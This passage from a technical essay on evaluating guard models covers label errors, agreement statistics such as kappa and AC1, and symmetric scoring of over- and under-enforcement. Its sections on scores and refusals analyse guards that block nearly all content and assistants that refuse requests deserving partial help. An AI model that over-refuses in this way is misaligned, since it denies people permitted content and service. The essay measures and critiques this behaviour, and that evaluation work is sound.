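| Mistake in doing the task | Raters marked a conversation unsafe because of the user's message, when the task was to judge the chatbot's reply | Clearer instructions, quality checks |
| Ambiguous policy | Raters disagreed on whether a chatbot may change the subject instead of refusing | Clearer policy |
| Different values | Millennials objected more than older raters when a chatbot gently steered a flat-earth believer to another topic | A decision about whose view counts |

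Labellers' values should matter less in a test of policy enforcement. A labeller who considers 12 cm blades harmless must still mark them as forbidden under Attic's rule. Values still matter where a rule leaves room for interpretation, as in "Do not insult other members", and Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and value disagreement are often hard to separate. If a majority vote decides whether "typical of you" is an insult, the gold label reflects the majority's understanding of the word "insult".

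*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) also distinguishes errors that come from the task from an annotator's random errors. Having annotators label some messages twice, a week apart, helps to separate the two. If an annotator changes a verdict, one of the two was probably a random error. An annotator who repeats a verdict that others reject has probably read the rule differently.

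### Two people and an adjudicator

The most direct method is to have two people label every message without conferring and then settle their differences. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a paper on tracking AI harms through social media comments, describes this method. If each person mislabels 5% of 1,000 messages, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 95 messages and agree on the wrong label for only two or three. An adjudicator can settle the 95 and note which clause decided each one, creating the new policy's first record of decisions.

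The method fails when both people make the same mistake. If both overlook the words "another person's" in Attic's rule on addresses, they will both mark messages in which sellers post their own addresses as violations, and the adjudicator will never see those messages. The method is also slow, because labelling 1,000 messages under 12 policies takes 24,000 readings.

### Binocular Labeling

Chakrabarti and colleagues devised a method called Binocular Labeling to reduce this work:

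1. People write a policy.
2. Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and people tidy the result.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labels the same messages under both versions.
4. People review only the messages whose labels differ, and choose the label more faithful to the original policy.
5. They revise the policy to remove the ambiguities they found, and repeat the process until the two sets of labels have an F1 above 0.9.

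If SafetyKit flags 200 of 1,000 messages under each version, and 180 of them under both, F1 is 0.9 and people have to review the 40 messages flagged under only one version. Those 40 are a good place to look for unclear wording, since only the wording changed.

But nobody checks the 960 matches. If SafetyKit overlooks an exception under both wordings, the two labels match and the error becomes a gold label. The paper calls for policies on which people agree with an F1 of at least 0.9, but the stopping rule in step 5 compares two sets of machine labels. It measures how consistently one tool applies the policy, and the tool may be consistently wrong. Having people label a random sample of the matches would give an estimate of the error rate. If 12 out of 300 are wrong, the rate is about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 7%.

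### Recording facts and computing the verdict

PolicyShiftBench, the benchmark in *PolicyShiftGuard*, records facts about each image separately from the verdict under each policy. Three models answer factual questions, such as whether the image shows a real weapon or serves medical education, and the majority answer becomes the recorded fact. A program then applies each policy to those facts as an explicit rule. Labeling the images under a new policy requires only a new rule, and anyone can trace a label back to the facts behind it.

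The models answered 53 questions about each of 8,973 images and were unanimous on 97.5% of the answers. Many of these answers were probably easy, since the answer to nearly every question about a landscape photograph is "no". The models can also all make the same mistake, so a unanimous answer can still be wrong.

Labels can also be wrong when the policy text and the program differ, because the guard reads the text while the label comes from the program's rule. The benchmark's social media policy lists medical and educational content as allowed. But the program's rule exempts only art, sport and cultural customs from the ban on exposed genitals, so an anatomical photograph gets the label "forbidden". The policy text also contradicts itself, because its list of bans has the same narrow exemptions, and the rule follows the bans. The lingerie shop's policy avoids this contradiction by allowing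 medical content only if it triggers none of the bans.

This method also depends on asking the right questions in advance. A program can't apply a rule on tethered goods if nobody recorded whether each device needs an account.

Without seeing the labels, the benchmark's internal reviewers gave the same answer as the label in 88% of cases on the Adaptive split and 90% on the Shift split. When they saw the labels, they accepted 95% as reasonable. The paper attributes the difference to the difficulty of the task, since people miss small clauses that change the answer. That is plausible, but people also tend to accept an answer they are shown, so more than 5% of the labels may be wrong. The paper also gives no sample size. With 100 reviewed labels, the 95% confidence interval around a rate of 95% would run from 89% to 98%. Reviewers could instead record their own answer first, then see the label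 and name the clause that decides between the two.

### A vote among models

For SafePyramid, Zhang and colleagues had one model write each policy and three others vote on whether the chatbot had broken each rule. The three models worked through a checklist and cited evidence from the conversation. They labeled 61,699 rules this way, which is more than most teams could afford to have people label.

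Voting removes most errors that the models make independently. If each of three models errs on 10% of the rules, the majority errs on only 2.8%. But if all three misread the same 5% of the rules and make their other errors independently, each model still errs on 10%, and the majority errs on 5.8%.

Domain experts reviewed random samples in two rounds and agreed with the models over 90% of the time. The researchers removed the cases that the experts disputed or found ambiguous, but similar cases remain in the unreviewed part of the benchmark.

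The 90% figure also leaves a wide range of possible error rates. Random errors in 10% of the rule labels would limit a perfect model to 3% exact matches at the hardest level, but the best models reach almost 14%. Either the labels are more than 90% accurate or the tested models repeat the labelling models' mistakes. A human baseline would help decide between these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have one.

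### Agreement beyond chance

High raw agreement can mean very little. If two labellers each flag a random 5% of the messages, they agree on 90.5% of them without reading any. Agreement statistics correct for this, and *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) gives their usual form:

(*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

*A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both have this form but estimate *A*ₑ differently.

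A check that Rad and colleagues made on their AdaGuard data shows how far apart the two can be. Gemma-4-31B had written verdicts on message-policy pairs, with its reasoning. As an automatic evaluator, gpt-oss-120b scored each result from 1 to 5 on five criteria, with 4 as the pass mark. One human annotator then scored 82 of the same results. For the criterion of whether the final answer was correct, the published accuracy, F1 and AC1 fit only one set of counts: 73 results passed with both, 3 failed with both, and 6 passed with only one. If those 6 are split evenly, the table is:

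| | Evaluator: pass | Evaluator: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator: pass** | 73 | 3 |
| **Annotator: fail** | 3 | 3 |

They agree on 76 of 82 results, so *A*ₒ = 0.927. Each also passes 76 of 82. Kappa's *A*ₑ is the agreement of two raters who guess at those rates, 0.927² + 0.073² = 0.864. AC1 treats such lopsided labels as a sign that guessing is rare. Its *A*ₑ is 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the average pass rate, which gives 0.136. The results are:

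κ = (0.927 − 0.864) / (1 − 0.864) = 0.46

AC1 = (0.927 − 0.136) / (1 − 0.136) = 0.915

*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives the usual scale for kappa, on which 0.46 is "moderate" agreement and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports a kappa of 0.000 for some subsets in which one annotator gave every item the same label. AC1 avoids this problem, but *Multi-Label Agreement* notes that it assumes a different model of chance and so can't simply replace kappa. According to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, recent language studies with very uneven labels report both measures.

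The report should also include the four counts, because neither statistic shows how weak the agreement on failures is. Here the counts show that the annotator, the evaluator or both failed nine results, and that the two agreed on only three of those nine.

AC1 averaged 0.862 over the five criteria. This supports using gpt-oss-120b to accept or reject generated results, since it mostly made the same decisions as the one human annotator. It doesn't establish that people would reach the gold verdicts on their own, because the annotator scored finished answers. Having only one annotator also makes it impossible to measure whether people agree with each other. Rad and colleagues describe the check as a test of the evaluator, not of the released labels.

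### How label errors distort error rates

Wrong labels are common even in well-known test sets. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a paper on a coding benchmark, cites an estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten such sets.

Suppose that 100 of Attic's 1,000 test messages are truly forbidden, and that 5% of the labels in each group, forbidden and permitted, are wrong at random. A guard lets through 10% of the forbidden messages (its under-enforcement rate) and blocks 5% of the permitted ones (its over-enforcement rate). The messages labeled "forbidden" then include 95 that are forbidden and 45 that are permitted. On average, the guard lets through 9.5 of the 95 and, correctly, 42.75 of the 45. Its measured under-enforcement rate is therefore 52.25/140, or 37%, nearly four times the true rate. The measured over-enforcement rate barely changes,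 because only five of the 860 messages labeled "permitted" are labeled wrongly. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found the same asymmetry in simulations of medical tests for a disease that 10% of patients have.

Labels for an old policy are likely to be better than labels for a new one, and this difference alone can create a gap between seen and unseen policies. The table compares three sets of labels, with 100 forbidden messages out of 1,000 in each. Rates are in per cent:

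| Policy and labels | True under-enforcement | Measured | True over-enforcement | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, 1% random errors | 10 | 17.1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Unseen, 5% random errors | 10 | 37.3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Unseen, errors shared with the guard | 25 | 10.7 | 5 | 4.9 |

In the first two rows, the guard is equally good on both policies, but its measured miss rate is 20 points higher on the unseen one. In the last row, the guard actually misses 25 violations, but the labelling model marked 16 of them as allowed. That leaves 9 misses among 84 labelled violations, so the guard seems to do better on the unseen policy than on the seen one.

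Including more forbidden messages in the test reduces the effect of random label errors on the measured under-enforcement rate. With 500 messages of each kind and 5% random errors, that rate is 14% instead of 37%. This doesn't help with errors that the guard and the labels share. Rechecking only the guard's apparent mistakes doesn't help either, because every correction raises the guard's score and the shared errors remain. People should also recheck a random sample of the items on which the guard and the labels agree.

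### When the labelling model is related to the tested one

Shared errors are more likely when the labelling model and the tested model come from the same family. Suppose a test of 1,000 items has 50 wrong labels, and two guards each judge 90% of the items correctly. Guard E comes from the labelling model's family and makes 40 of the same 50 errors. Guard F makes its errors independently of the labels. Measured against these labels, E scores 93% and F scores 86%.

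This could have affected AdaGuard's test. Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b generated and checked the verdicts in Rad and colleagues' study, and the four highest-scoring models on the test are all Gemma or gpt-oss models or were built from them. They may simply be the best models in the comparison, since several of the others are older guards with a built-in list of harms. But the untrained Gemma-4-26B, whose high score made AdaGuard's look less impressive, may have scored well partly because a related model helped make the labels.

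SafePyramid's results are less concerning. SafePyramid tested newer versions of all four labelling models, and one of them, Grok-4.3, had the lowest average exact-match score of the ten general models. Using four model families for labelling probably limits any one family's advantage, but it doesn't remove errors that all four share.

*Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026), a paper on scoring machine-written medical reports, acknowledges the same risk in its labels. Its checks include repeating the labelling, testing whether one labelling model's bias affects the ranking, and comparing the labels with experts'. For a guard benchmark, a first check that takes little effort is to get a second set of labels from an unrelated model family. If the ranking changes, people should label the items where the two sets differ.

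### What to do with ambiguous cases

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies items without a stable best answer as a recurring source of bad labels. Such items may be useful in training, where noise averages out, but they are poor test items because answers are scored as if every label were correct.

Discarding ambiguous messages also changes what the test measures. Suppose 3% of the messages are ambiguous under a seen policy and 15% under an unseen one, and a guard matches the adjudicator on 95% of clear messages and 60% of ambiguous ones. Its accuracy is 94% on the seen policy and 90% on the unseen one. Without the ambiguous messages, it is 95% on both. The second comparison fairly describes how the guard applies clear text, but it would mislead Attic about how often staff will have to overturn the guard's decisions.

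Evaluators can leave a message out of the main score if careful readers can defend both verdicts from the policy's text. They can keep these messages in a separate group and publish its size. Disagreement among labelling models is not enough reason to exclude a message, because models also disagree on difficult messages that have a clear correct verdict, such as one that falls under an exception to an exception.

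They can also ask the policy's owner to clarify the rule. If Attic changes "stop working" to "lose their main function", the speaker that still plays music is clearly allowed, and they can return it to the test under the revised policy.

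## Scoring over-enforcement and under-enforcement symmetrically

A guard model can make two kinds of error when its decisions are compared with the test messages' gold labels. It can block a penknife that Attic permits, or let through a machete that Attic forbids. Many published scores combine the two errors into one number that weights them unequally, often without anyone having chosen the weights.

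### Two rates and four summaries

The over-enforcement rate *O* and the under-enforcement rate *U* each have their own denominator:

*O* = permitted messages blocked / all permitted messages

*U* = forbidden messages let through / all forbidden messages

Most papers treat "forbidden" as the positive class, so they call *O* the false-positive rate and 1 − *U* the recall. Adding more forbidden messages of the same difficulty to a test changes neither rate.

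Three summary measures treat the over-enforcement rate *O* and the under-enforcement rate *U* alike. Balanced accuracy is 1 − (*O* + *U*)/2. The worse-side error is max(*O*, *U*). The skew is *O* − *U*, which is positive for a guard that errs more toward over-enforcement.

Suppose a lenient guard has *O* = 5% and *U* = 45%, and a harsh guard has *O* = 45% and *U* = 5%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75%, and so does an even guard with *O* = *U* = 25%. The worse-side error is 45% for the lenient and harsh guards and 25% for the even one. The skew is −40 points for the lenient guard and +40 for the harsh one. If a guard outputs a graded risk score, its owner can also use the skew to decide which way to move the cut-off.

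The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) works from counts. Let TP and FN be the numbers of forbidden messages that the guard flags and misses, and FP and TN the numbers of permitted messages that it flags and passes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and verdicts chosen by coin toss score 0 on average. If a guard gives every message the same verdict, the formula becomes 0/0, and a limit argument supports setting the score to 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the MCC because it is high only if the classifier does well on both classes. It also stays the same if "forbidden" and "allowed" swap roles.

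MCC still depends on the mix of messages. If *q* is the share of messages that the policy forbids and *s* the share that the guard flags, the formula becomes

MCC = (1 − *O* − *U*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / (*s*(1 − *s*)))

The lenient and harsh guards both get an MCC of 0.55 when half the messages are forbidden. When a tenth are forbidden, the lenient guard gets 0.50 and the harsh one gets 0.30. MCC is therefore symmetric between the two errors only when the test has equal numbers of forbidden and permitted messages.

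### What F1 rewards

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It leaves out TN, the permitted messages that the guard correctly passed, and it changes if permitted messages are treated as the positive class instead. On 100 forbidden and 100 permitted messages, the lenient guard catches 55 violations and wrongly flags 5 messages, so its F1 is 110/160, or 0.69. The harsh guard catches 95 and wrongly flags 45, so its F1 is 190/240, or 0.79. Both guards make 50 errors, with the numbers of missed violations and wrong flags swapped, but the one that blocks too much scores 0.10 higher.

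With fewer forbidden messages, the preference reverses:

| | Lenient guard | Harsh guard |
|---|---|---|
| *O* and *U* | 5%, 45% | 45%, 5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| F1, half of messages forbidden | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| F1, a third forbidden | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1, a tenth forbidden | 0.55 | 0.32 |

An evaluator who reports only F1 has in effect let the composition of the test decide which error matters more.

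A guard that flags every message misses no violations (*U* = 0) but wrongly flags every permitted message (*O* = 1). Its F1 is 2*q*/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the share of messages that are forbidden. This gives 0.67 when half the messages are forbidden and 0.18 when a tenth are. An F1 score means little without this baseline for comparison.

One row of results in *PolicyShiftGuard* shows why. On the Adaptive split of its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-3B has an accuracy of 50.0% and an F1 of 65.9%. The split contains 500 forbidden and 500 permitted items, so these two figures determine both error rates, and the same calculation works for the other models:

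| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | *O* (%) | *U* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.0 | 65.9 | 97 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.7 | 3.5 | 0 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 57.8 | 13 | 54 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.1 | 67.0 | 21 | 39 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B blocks nearly every image, and its F1 is slightly below the 66.7% it would get by blocking them all. That is still eight points above GPT-5.4, and only Gemini and the two PolicyShiftGuard models have a higher F1. Qwen3.5-0.8B passes nearly every image, and its F1 is 3.5%. Balanced accuracy correctly scores both Qwen models at about 50%, which is what a model would get by blocking every image or passing every image.

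PolicyShiftGuard-3B does worse on policies withheld from its training mainly because it misses more violations. Its under-enforcement rate rises from 20% on the Adaptive split to 64% on the Shift split, while its over-enforcement rate rises from 6% to 13%. Over a third of the missed violations on the Shift split come from the identity-verification policy described earlier, which forbids every image without an identity document, but the under-enforcement rate would still be above 50% without them.

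F1 can also fall when a guard's error rates stay the same. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark whose items have five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. Half of the items are benign, and the rest are split equally among the other four levels. A strict regime forbids everything that isn't benign (50% of the items), a moderate regime forbids 37.5%, and a loose one 25%. On user prompts, the guard Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen had an F1 of 83.0% under the strict regime, 75.2% under the moderate one and 67.1% under the loose one. The paper presents this as inconsistency across regimes, but a guard with *O* = 26% and *U* = 10.5% under all three would score 83%, 77% and 67%. Qwen3Guard's error rates may have changed between regimes, but the F1 scores alone can't show this.

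In the same study, WildGuard's scores on chatbot responses, 66.67% under the strict regime and 54.55% under the moderate one, also match the flag-everything formula to the second decimal. Ding and colleagues used a validation set to choose a separate cut-off for each regime, and for their own guard they chose the cut-offs that maximised F1. If they did the same for WildGuard, they ended up with cut-offs at which it blocks every response.

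Averaging the F1 for "forbidden" and the F1 for "allowed" avoids favoring one class when the test is evenly split, so the lenient and the harsh guard would both get 0.74. But the average changes with the share of forbidden messages and doesn't show which error a guard makes. *Poly-Guard* (2025), the dataset of specialist rules, more usefully reports recall and the false-positive rate alongside F1. It uses final verdicts rather than risk scores because many commercial guards don't disclose a score.

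### Tests that contain only forbidden items

Some safety benchmarks contain nothing that a guard should permit. On these, over-enforcement is undefined, precision is 1 by construction, and a guard can get a perfect score by flagging everything. In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on two such benchmarks, AILuminate (1,204 prompts) and Do-Not-Answer (939 prompts), and reported only recall because F1 would add no information. They also used two mixed benchmarks, one on general safety and one on financial services.

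Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small general model, had the highest recall of the ten models on both one-sided benchmarks, 0.99 and 0.95. On the mixed financial benchmark, its recall was 0.98 but its precision was only 0.38, so more than six in ten of its flags were wrong, and its F1 of 0.54 was the lowest of the ten. The unfamiliar financial policy can't fully explain this result, because the model also had the lowest precision, 0.57, on the mixed general benchmark.

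Even with both precision and recall, readers can't calculate the over-enforcement rate, *O*, without knowing *q*, the share of items that are forbidden. If precision is 0.38 and recall is 0.98, *O* is about 53% when a quarter of the items are forbidden and about 18% when a tenth are. Readers could work out *O* if the paper added just the number of permitted items.

A test made up only of harmless questions that sound dangerous is just as one-sided. It can measure over-enforcement, but a guard that permits everything will rank first. Combining a forbidden-only set with a permitted-only set from another source doesn't fully solve the problem, because a guard can tell the sets apart by style if, for example, the forbidden prompts are short commands and the permitted ones are long, polite questions.

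### Stricter and looser policies in equal numbers

A test with both violating and permitted messages can still favour strict or lenient guards, because its policies may be mostly strict or mostly lenient. A guard that sticks to its default verdicts, the ones it would give without a policy, under-enforces stricter policies and over-enforces looser ones.

Suppose the default gives the wrong verdict on 80% of the forbidden test messages under each stricter policy, and on 80% of the permitted ones under each looser policy, and makes no other errors. A guard that ignores the policy text would then get these average rates on a test of six policies:

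| Policies in the test | *O* (%) | *U* (%) | Skew (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stricter, 1 looser | 13 | 67 | −53 |
| 3 stricter, 3 looser | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 stricter, 5 looser | 67 | 13 | +53 |

The guard is the same in every row, but it looks too lenient in the top row and too harsh in the bottom one. Using equal numbers of stricter and looser policies removes this effect from the average. The evaluator should also publish separate rates for the two groups, because the zero in the middle row hides a skew of −80 points under the stricter policies and +80 under the looser ones.

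Another weakness of a test with only stricter policies is that a guard could pass it by learning to block more whenever it sees a custom policy. Training only on stricter policies carries the same risk. Liu and colleagues edited policies only to forbid prompts that had been allowed, and when they trained a model with these edits alone, half of its flags on the financial benchmark were wrong.

To find a model's default, the evaluator can run the model on the test messages without a policy, as Barreto and colleagues did, or ask the model directly. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) gives models a questionnaire on 45 categories of harm, which offers three answers: refuse by default, comply by default, or "it depends". The answers help to choose topics, but a model may not behave as it says it does, so the evaluator should confirm the default with actual verdicts. Defaults also differ between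 models. A policy that permits nudity in art may be looser than one model's default and stricter than another's, so a set of policies balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another. When comparing several models, the evaluator can keep the policies fixed and sort them into stricter and looser for each model separately.

The messages need the same balance. Suppose a test has 100 permitted listings, all close to the policy's boundary, and the harsh guard wrongly blocks 45 of them. If the evaluator adds 1,000 listings for bicycles and lamps, and the guard passes them all, *O* drops from 45% to 4%, though the guard is no better at the difficult listings. A test of Attic's 10 cm limit should include equal numbers of 9 cm and 11 cm blades, along with listings that resemble a violation in some other way. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) applies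 this idea to nine company policies, with 25 requests each, by choosing compliant requests that relate to the policy. With so few requests, a single error can move a policy's rate by several points.

In the *FlexGuard* benchmark, the moderate regime has equal numbers of items just below and just above its cut-off, one severity level on each side. The strict regime doesn't have this balance. Its permitted items are all benign, and its forbidden items range from low severity to extreme.

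### Rates for each policy before the average

A test can be balanced overall but badly unbalanced within each policy. PolicyShiftBench's Adaptive split has 500 permitted and 500 forbidden items, spread over seven risk categories that each have their own policies. We can estimate the balance within a category from the scores of the two Qwen models in the table above, because one blocks nearly everything and the other passes nearly everything. On text within images, the model that passes nearly everything scored 100% and the one that blocks nearly everything scored 1.1%, so practically all 92 of those items must be permitted. On nudity, the first model scored 17.4% and the second 82.4%, so over four fifths of the 386 items are forbidden.

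A guard could get about 75% of the split right without reading a policy, by blocking every item in the nudity category and passing every other item. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash both scored lower.

Averaging the seven category accuracies makes matters worse:

| Model | Accuracy over all items (%) | Average of category accuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (passes nearly everything) | 50.7 | 69.5 |
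| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (blocks nearly everything) | 50.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1 | 67.0 |

Several small categories consist mostly of permitted items, and the average gives each of them the same weight as the nudity category. A model that hardly uses the policies therefore overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The evaluation should instead compute *O* and *U* separately for each policy and then average each rate over the policies. A policy with only permitted items contributes to the average *O* but has no *U*, so the report should state how many policies each average covers. It should also show the individual rates, because opposite errors on two policies can cancel out. In SafeEditBench, by Piao and colleagues, readers cannot tell from the overall scores of 22.7% for Llama Guard and 41.2% for GLM-4V-9B that the two models reached opposite extremes under the most permissive policy.

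### Assistants that refuse, partly answer or comply

Si and colleagues distinguish three actions an assistant can take (comply, guide and reject). These run from most to least permissive, so the two error rates still apply. A response more restrictive than the policy requires is over-enforcement, and a more permissive one is under-enforcement. *O* then covers the requests on which the assistant could have been too restrictive, and *U* covers those on which it could have been too permissive.

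Suppose the trading group's shopping assistant gets 100 requests of each type:

| Policy requires | Complied | Partly answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Partly answer | 10 | 75 | 15 |
| Refuse | 3 | 7 | 90 |

The shopping assistant's over-enforcement rate is (8 + 4 + 15)/200, or 13.5%, and its under-enforcement rate is (10 + 3 + 7)/200, or 10%. The middle row is the hardest to score, and evaluators sometimes drop it. Si and colleagues removed 21 "partial" items from a set of 200 because their safety judges could only answer safe or unsafe. Dropping the middle row here would lower the over-enforcement rate to 12% and leave out the assistant's 15 wrongful refusals of requests that deserved a partial answer.

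A partial answer can also contain both errors. Say a buyer asks how to return a faulty kettle and where the seller lives. The assistant should explain the return and withhold the address. If it gives the address and leaves out the return procedure, it under-enforces the policy on the address and over-enforces it on the return. Evaluators can count the two failures separately if they list required and forbidden content, as *Beyond Single-Policy* by Liu and colleagues does.

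The evaluator also has to define a refusal. *SpecAlign* instructs its judge to count direct refusals, safety boilerplate without an attempt to answer, and evasive replies, but not substantive answers with a brief warning. This definition suits a test where the policy requires full compliance, but it could penalise an assistant for following a policy of guiding the user, because the judge might count a helpful redirection as an evasion.

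Si and colleagues combine safety and helpfulness in the CoSA-Score, which an earlier paper introduced. Each response has a helpfulness *h* between 0 and 1 and a safety value *s* of 1 or −1, and the score is the average of *h* × *s*. A flat refusal has *h* near 0, so an assistant that refuses everything scores about 0. One that fully complies with everything scores 1 − 2*q*, where *q* is again the forbidden share. Both score about 0 when half the requests are forbidden, but the assistant that always complies scores 0.5 when a quarter are forbidden, so this score also needs a balanced test.

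A low helpfulness score isn't evidence of over-enforcement unless the policy called for help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.03 to 0.04 for helpfulness on the HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks, which consist of harmful requests. Si and colleagues interpret these scores as blanket rejection, but under a policy that requires refusal, the model did what it should. Under their own policy, which requires guidance, the same refusals would be over-enforcement. To show that the model rejects indiscriminately, they would need its refusal rate on permitted requests.

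### When the model gives no verdict

Models sometimes decline to judge a message because the message itself is offensive. Zhang and colleagues exclude these cases from SafePyramid's scores and publish a refusal rate beside them. The exclusion affects the ranking. Their main measure is the rule matching rate, a partial-credit score explained below, and the right-hand column here counts each refusal as a failure, assuming that refusals are spread evenly over the three levels:

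| Model | Refusals to judge (%) | Matching rate, refusals excluded (%) | Matching rate, refusals as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.9 | 54.2 | 49.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.1 | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.4 | 52.3 | 50.5 |

GPT-5.5's lead disappears, and Kimi-K2.6 moves ahead by a fraction of a point.

For a yes-or-no verdict, the effect of a refusal depends on what the service does next. Some services hold a message until they have a verdict, and others publish it. Suppose a guard judges 1,000 messages, half of them forbidden, and refuses to judge 40 forbidden and 10 permitted ones. It gets 10% of the remaining messages wrong on each side:

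| Treatment of refusals | *O* (%) | *U* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Message held | 11.8 | 9.2 |
| Message published | 9.8 | 17.2 |

Models are likely to refuse most often on the worst content, so excluding refusals can hide a large share of the missed violations on a service that publishes by default. Evaluators should report the number of refusals separately for forbidden and permitted messages, so that readers can calculate the row that fits their service.

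### Many rules at once

When a guard checks several policies or rules together, the strictest score counts a message as correct only if every verdict on it is right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses this score for an internal test and adds F1 on two public datasets. All figures are in per cent:

| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
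|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

Guard training raised the larger model's score by 14 points on the internal test but by less than 3 on each public dataset. The messages and policies differ, but the scoring could explain much of the gap. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each message had. If each had ten and errors were independent, the internal test scores of 32.5% without guard training and 46.3% with it would correspond to per-policy accuracies of 89.4% and 92.6%, only three points apart.

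The all-correct score also doesn't distinguish over-enforcement from under-enforcement. A message counts as wrong whether the guard flagged one policy by mistake, missed one violation, or missed ten. The score needs a baseline too. If a third of the messages broke none of the policies, a guard that never flagged anything would score 33%, slightly more than gpt-oss-120b.

SafePyramid, where the guard names the set of broken rules, has two measures that give partial credit. For each case, let *G* be the set of rules that the conversation really broke, and *P* the set that the guard named. FP is now the number of rules named by mistake, and FN the number missed. A case matches at threshold *τ* if

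max(FP, FN) ≤ (1 − *τ*) × |*G*|, with the right-hand side rounded down.

The rule matching rate is the share of cases that match, averaged over the thresholds 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. At 1.0 no errors are allowed, which gives the exact-match score. The rule disagreement rate adds up the errors over all cases and divides them by the total number of rules in either set:

RDR = Σ(FP + FN) / Σ|*P* ∪ *G*|

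For a policy of 16 rules with six broken, different answers would score as follows:

| Guard's answer | FP | FN | Matching credit | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broken rule missing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 17 |
| One rule too many | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 14 |
| One missing and one too many | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 29 |
| Three missing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 50 |
| Three too many | 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| No rules named | 0 | 6 | 0 | 100 |
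| All 16 rules named | 10 | 0 | 0 | 63 |

Much like the worse-side error, the matching rate treats missing and superfluous rules alike, but it uses counts instead of rates. As a rate, one missing rule is 17% of the six broken rules, while one superfluous rule is 10% of the ten unbroken ones. The disagreement rate penalises a missing rule more than a superfluous one, because each superfluous rule also enlarges the denominator. It therefore favours a guard that names too many rules over one that names too few.

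A reader can't tell from either measure which error a guard makes. The guard ShieldLM-14B, judging one rule at a time on SafePyramid's easiest level, had a disagreement rate of 64.0% and no exact matches. Flagging every rule would give about 66%, so ShieldLM may have flagged nearly everything, but other errors could produce the same figure. Computing *O* over all unbroken rules and *U* over all broken ones would settle the question, and the formulas already use these counts.

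### Unequal costs

Few services care equally about both errors. A missed threat can do far more damage than a delayed advertisement for a lamp. In the other direction, Liu and colleagues point out that some deployments may prefer a guard that seldom blocks legitimate content, even if it misses more violations. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) argues that expected cost, which puts a price on each type of error, is a better measure than MCC. If a missed violation costs *r* times as much as a wrongful block, the expected cost per message is

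*q* × *r* × *U* + (1 − *q*) × *O*

in units of one wrongful block. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages on Attic break the policy. The total costs are:

| Guard | Violations missed | Wrongful blocks | Cost, *r* = 1 | Cost, *r* = 9 | Cost, *r* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 45 | 45 | 90 | 450 | 945 |
| Harsh | 5 | 405 | 410 | 450 | 505 |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
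| Blocks nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 2,000 |

If a missed violation and a wrongful block count equally, the lenient guard is best, though it is barely better than no guard. If a missed violation counts 20 times as much as a wrongful block, the harsh guard is best, and the lenient one is worse than blocking everything.

The two guards tie at *r* = 9 because Attic has nine permitted messages for every forbidden one. Balanced accuracy, which also rates them equally, therefore implicitly treats one missed violation on this service as being as bad as nine wrongful blocks. Weighting the two error rates equally is a useful convention for comparing guards, but it implies a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is.

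This is the best reason to publish *O* and *U* before any weighted score. The right value of *r* differs between a children's forum and a news archive, and even between rules on the same service. The value of *q* changes from month to month. Readers can use the two rates to calculate a weighted score for any values of *r* and *q*, but they can't recover the rates from a weighted score alone.

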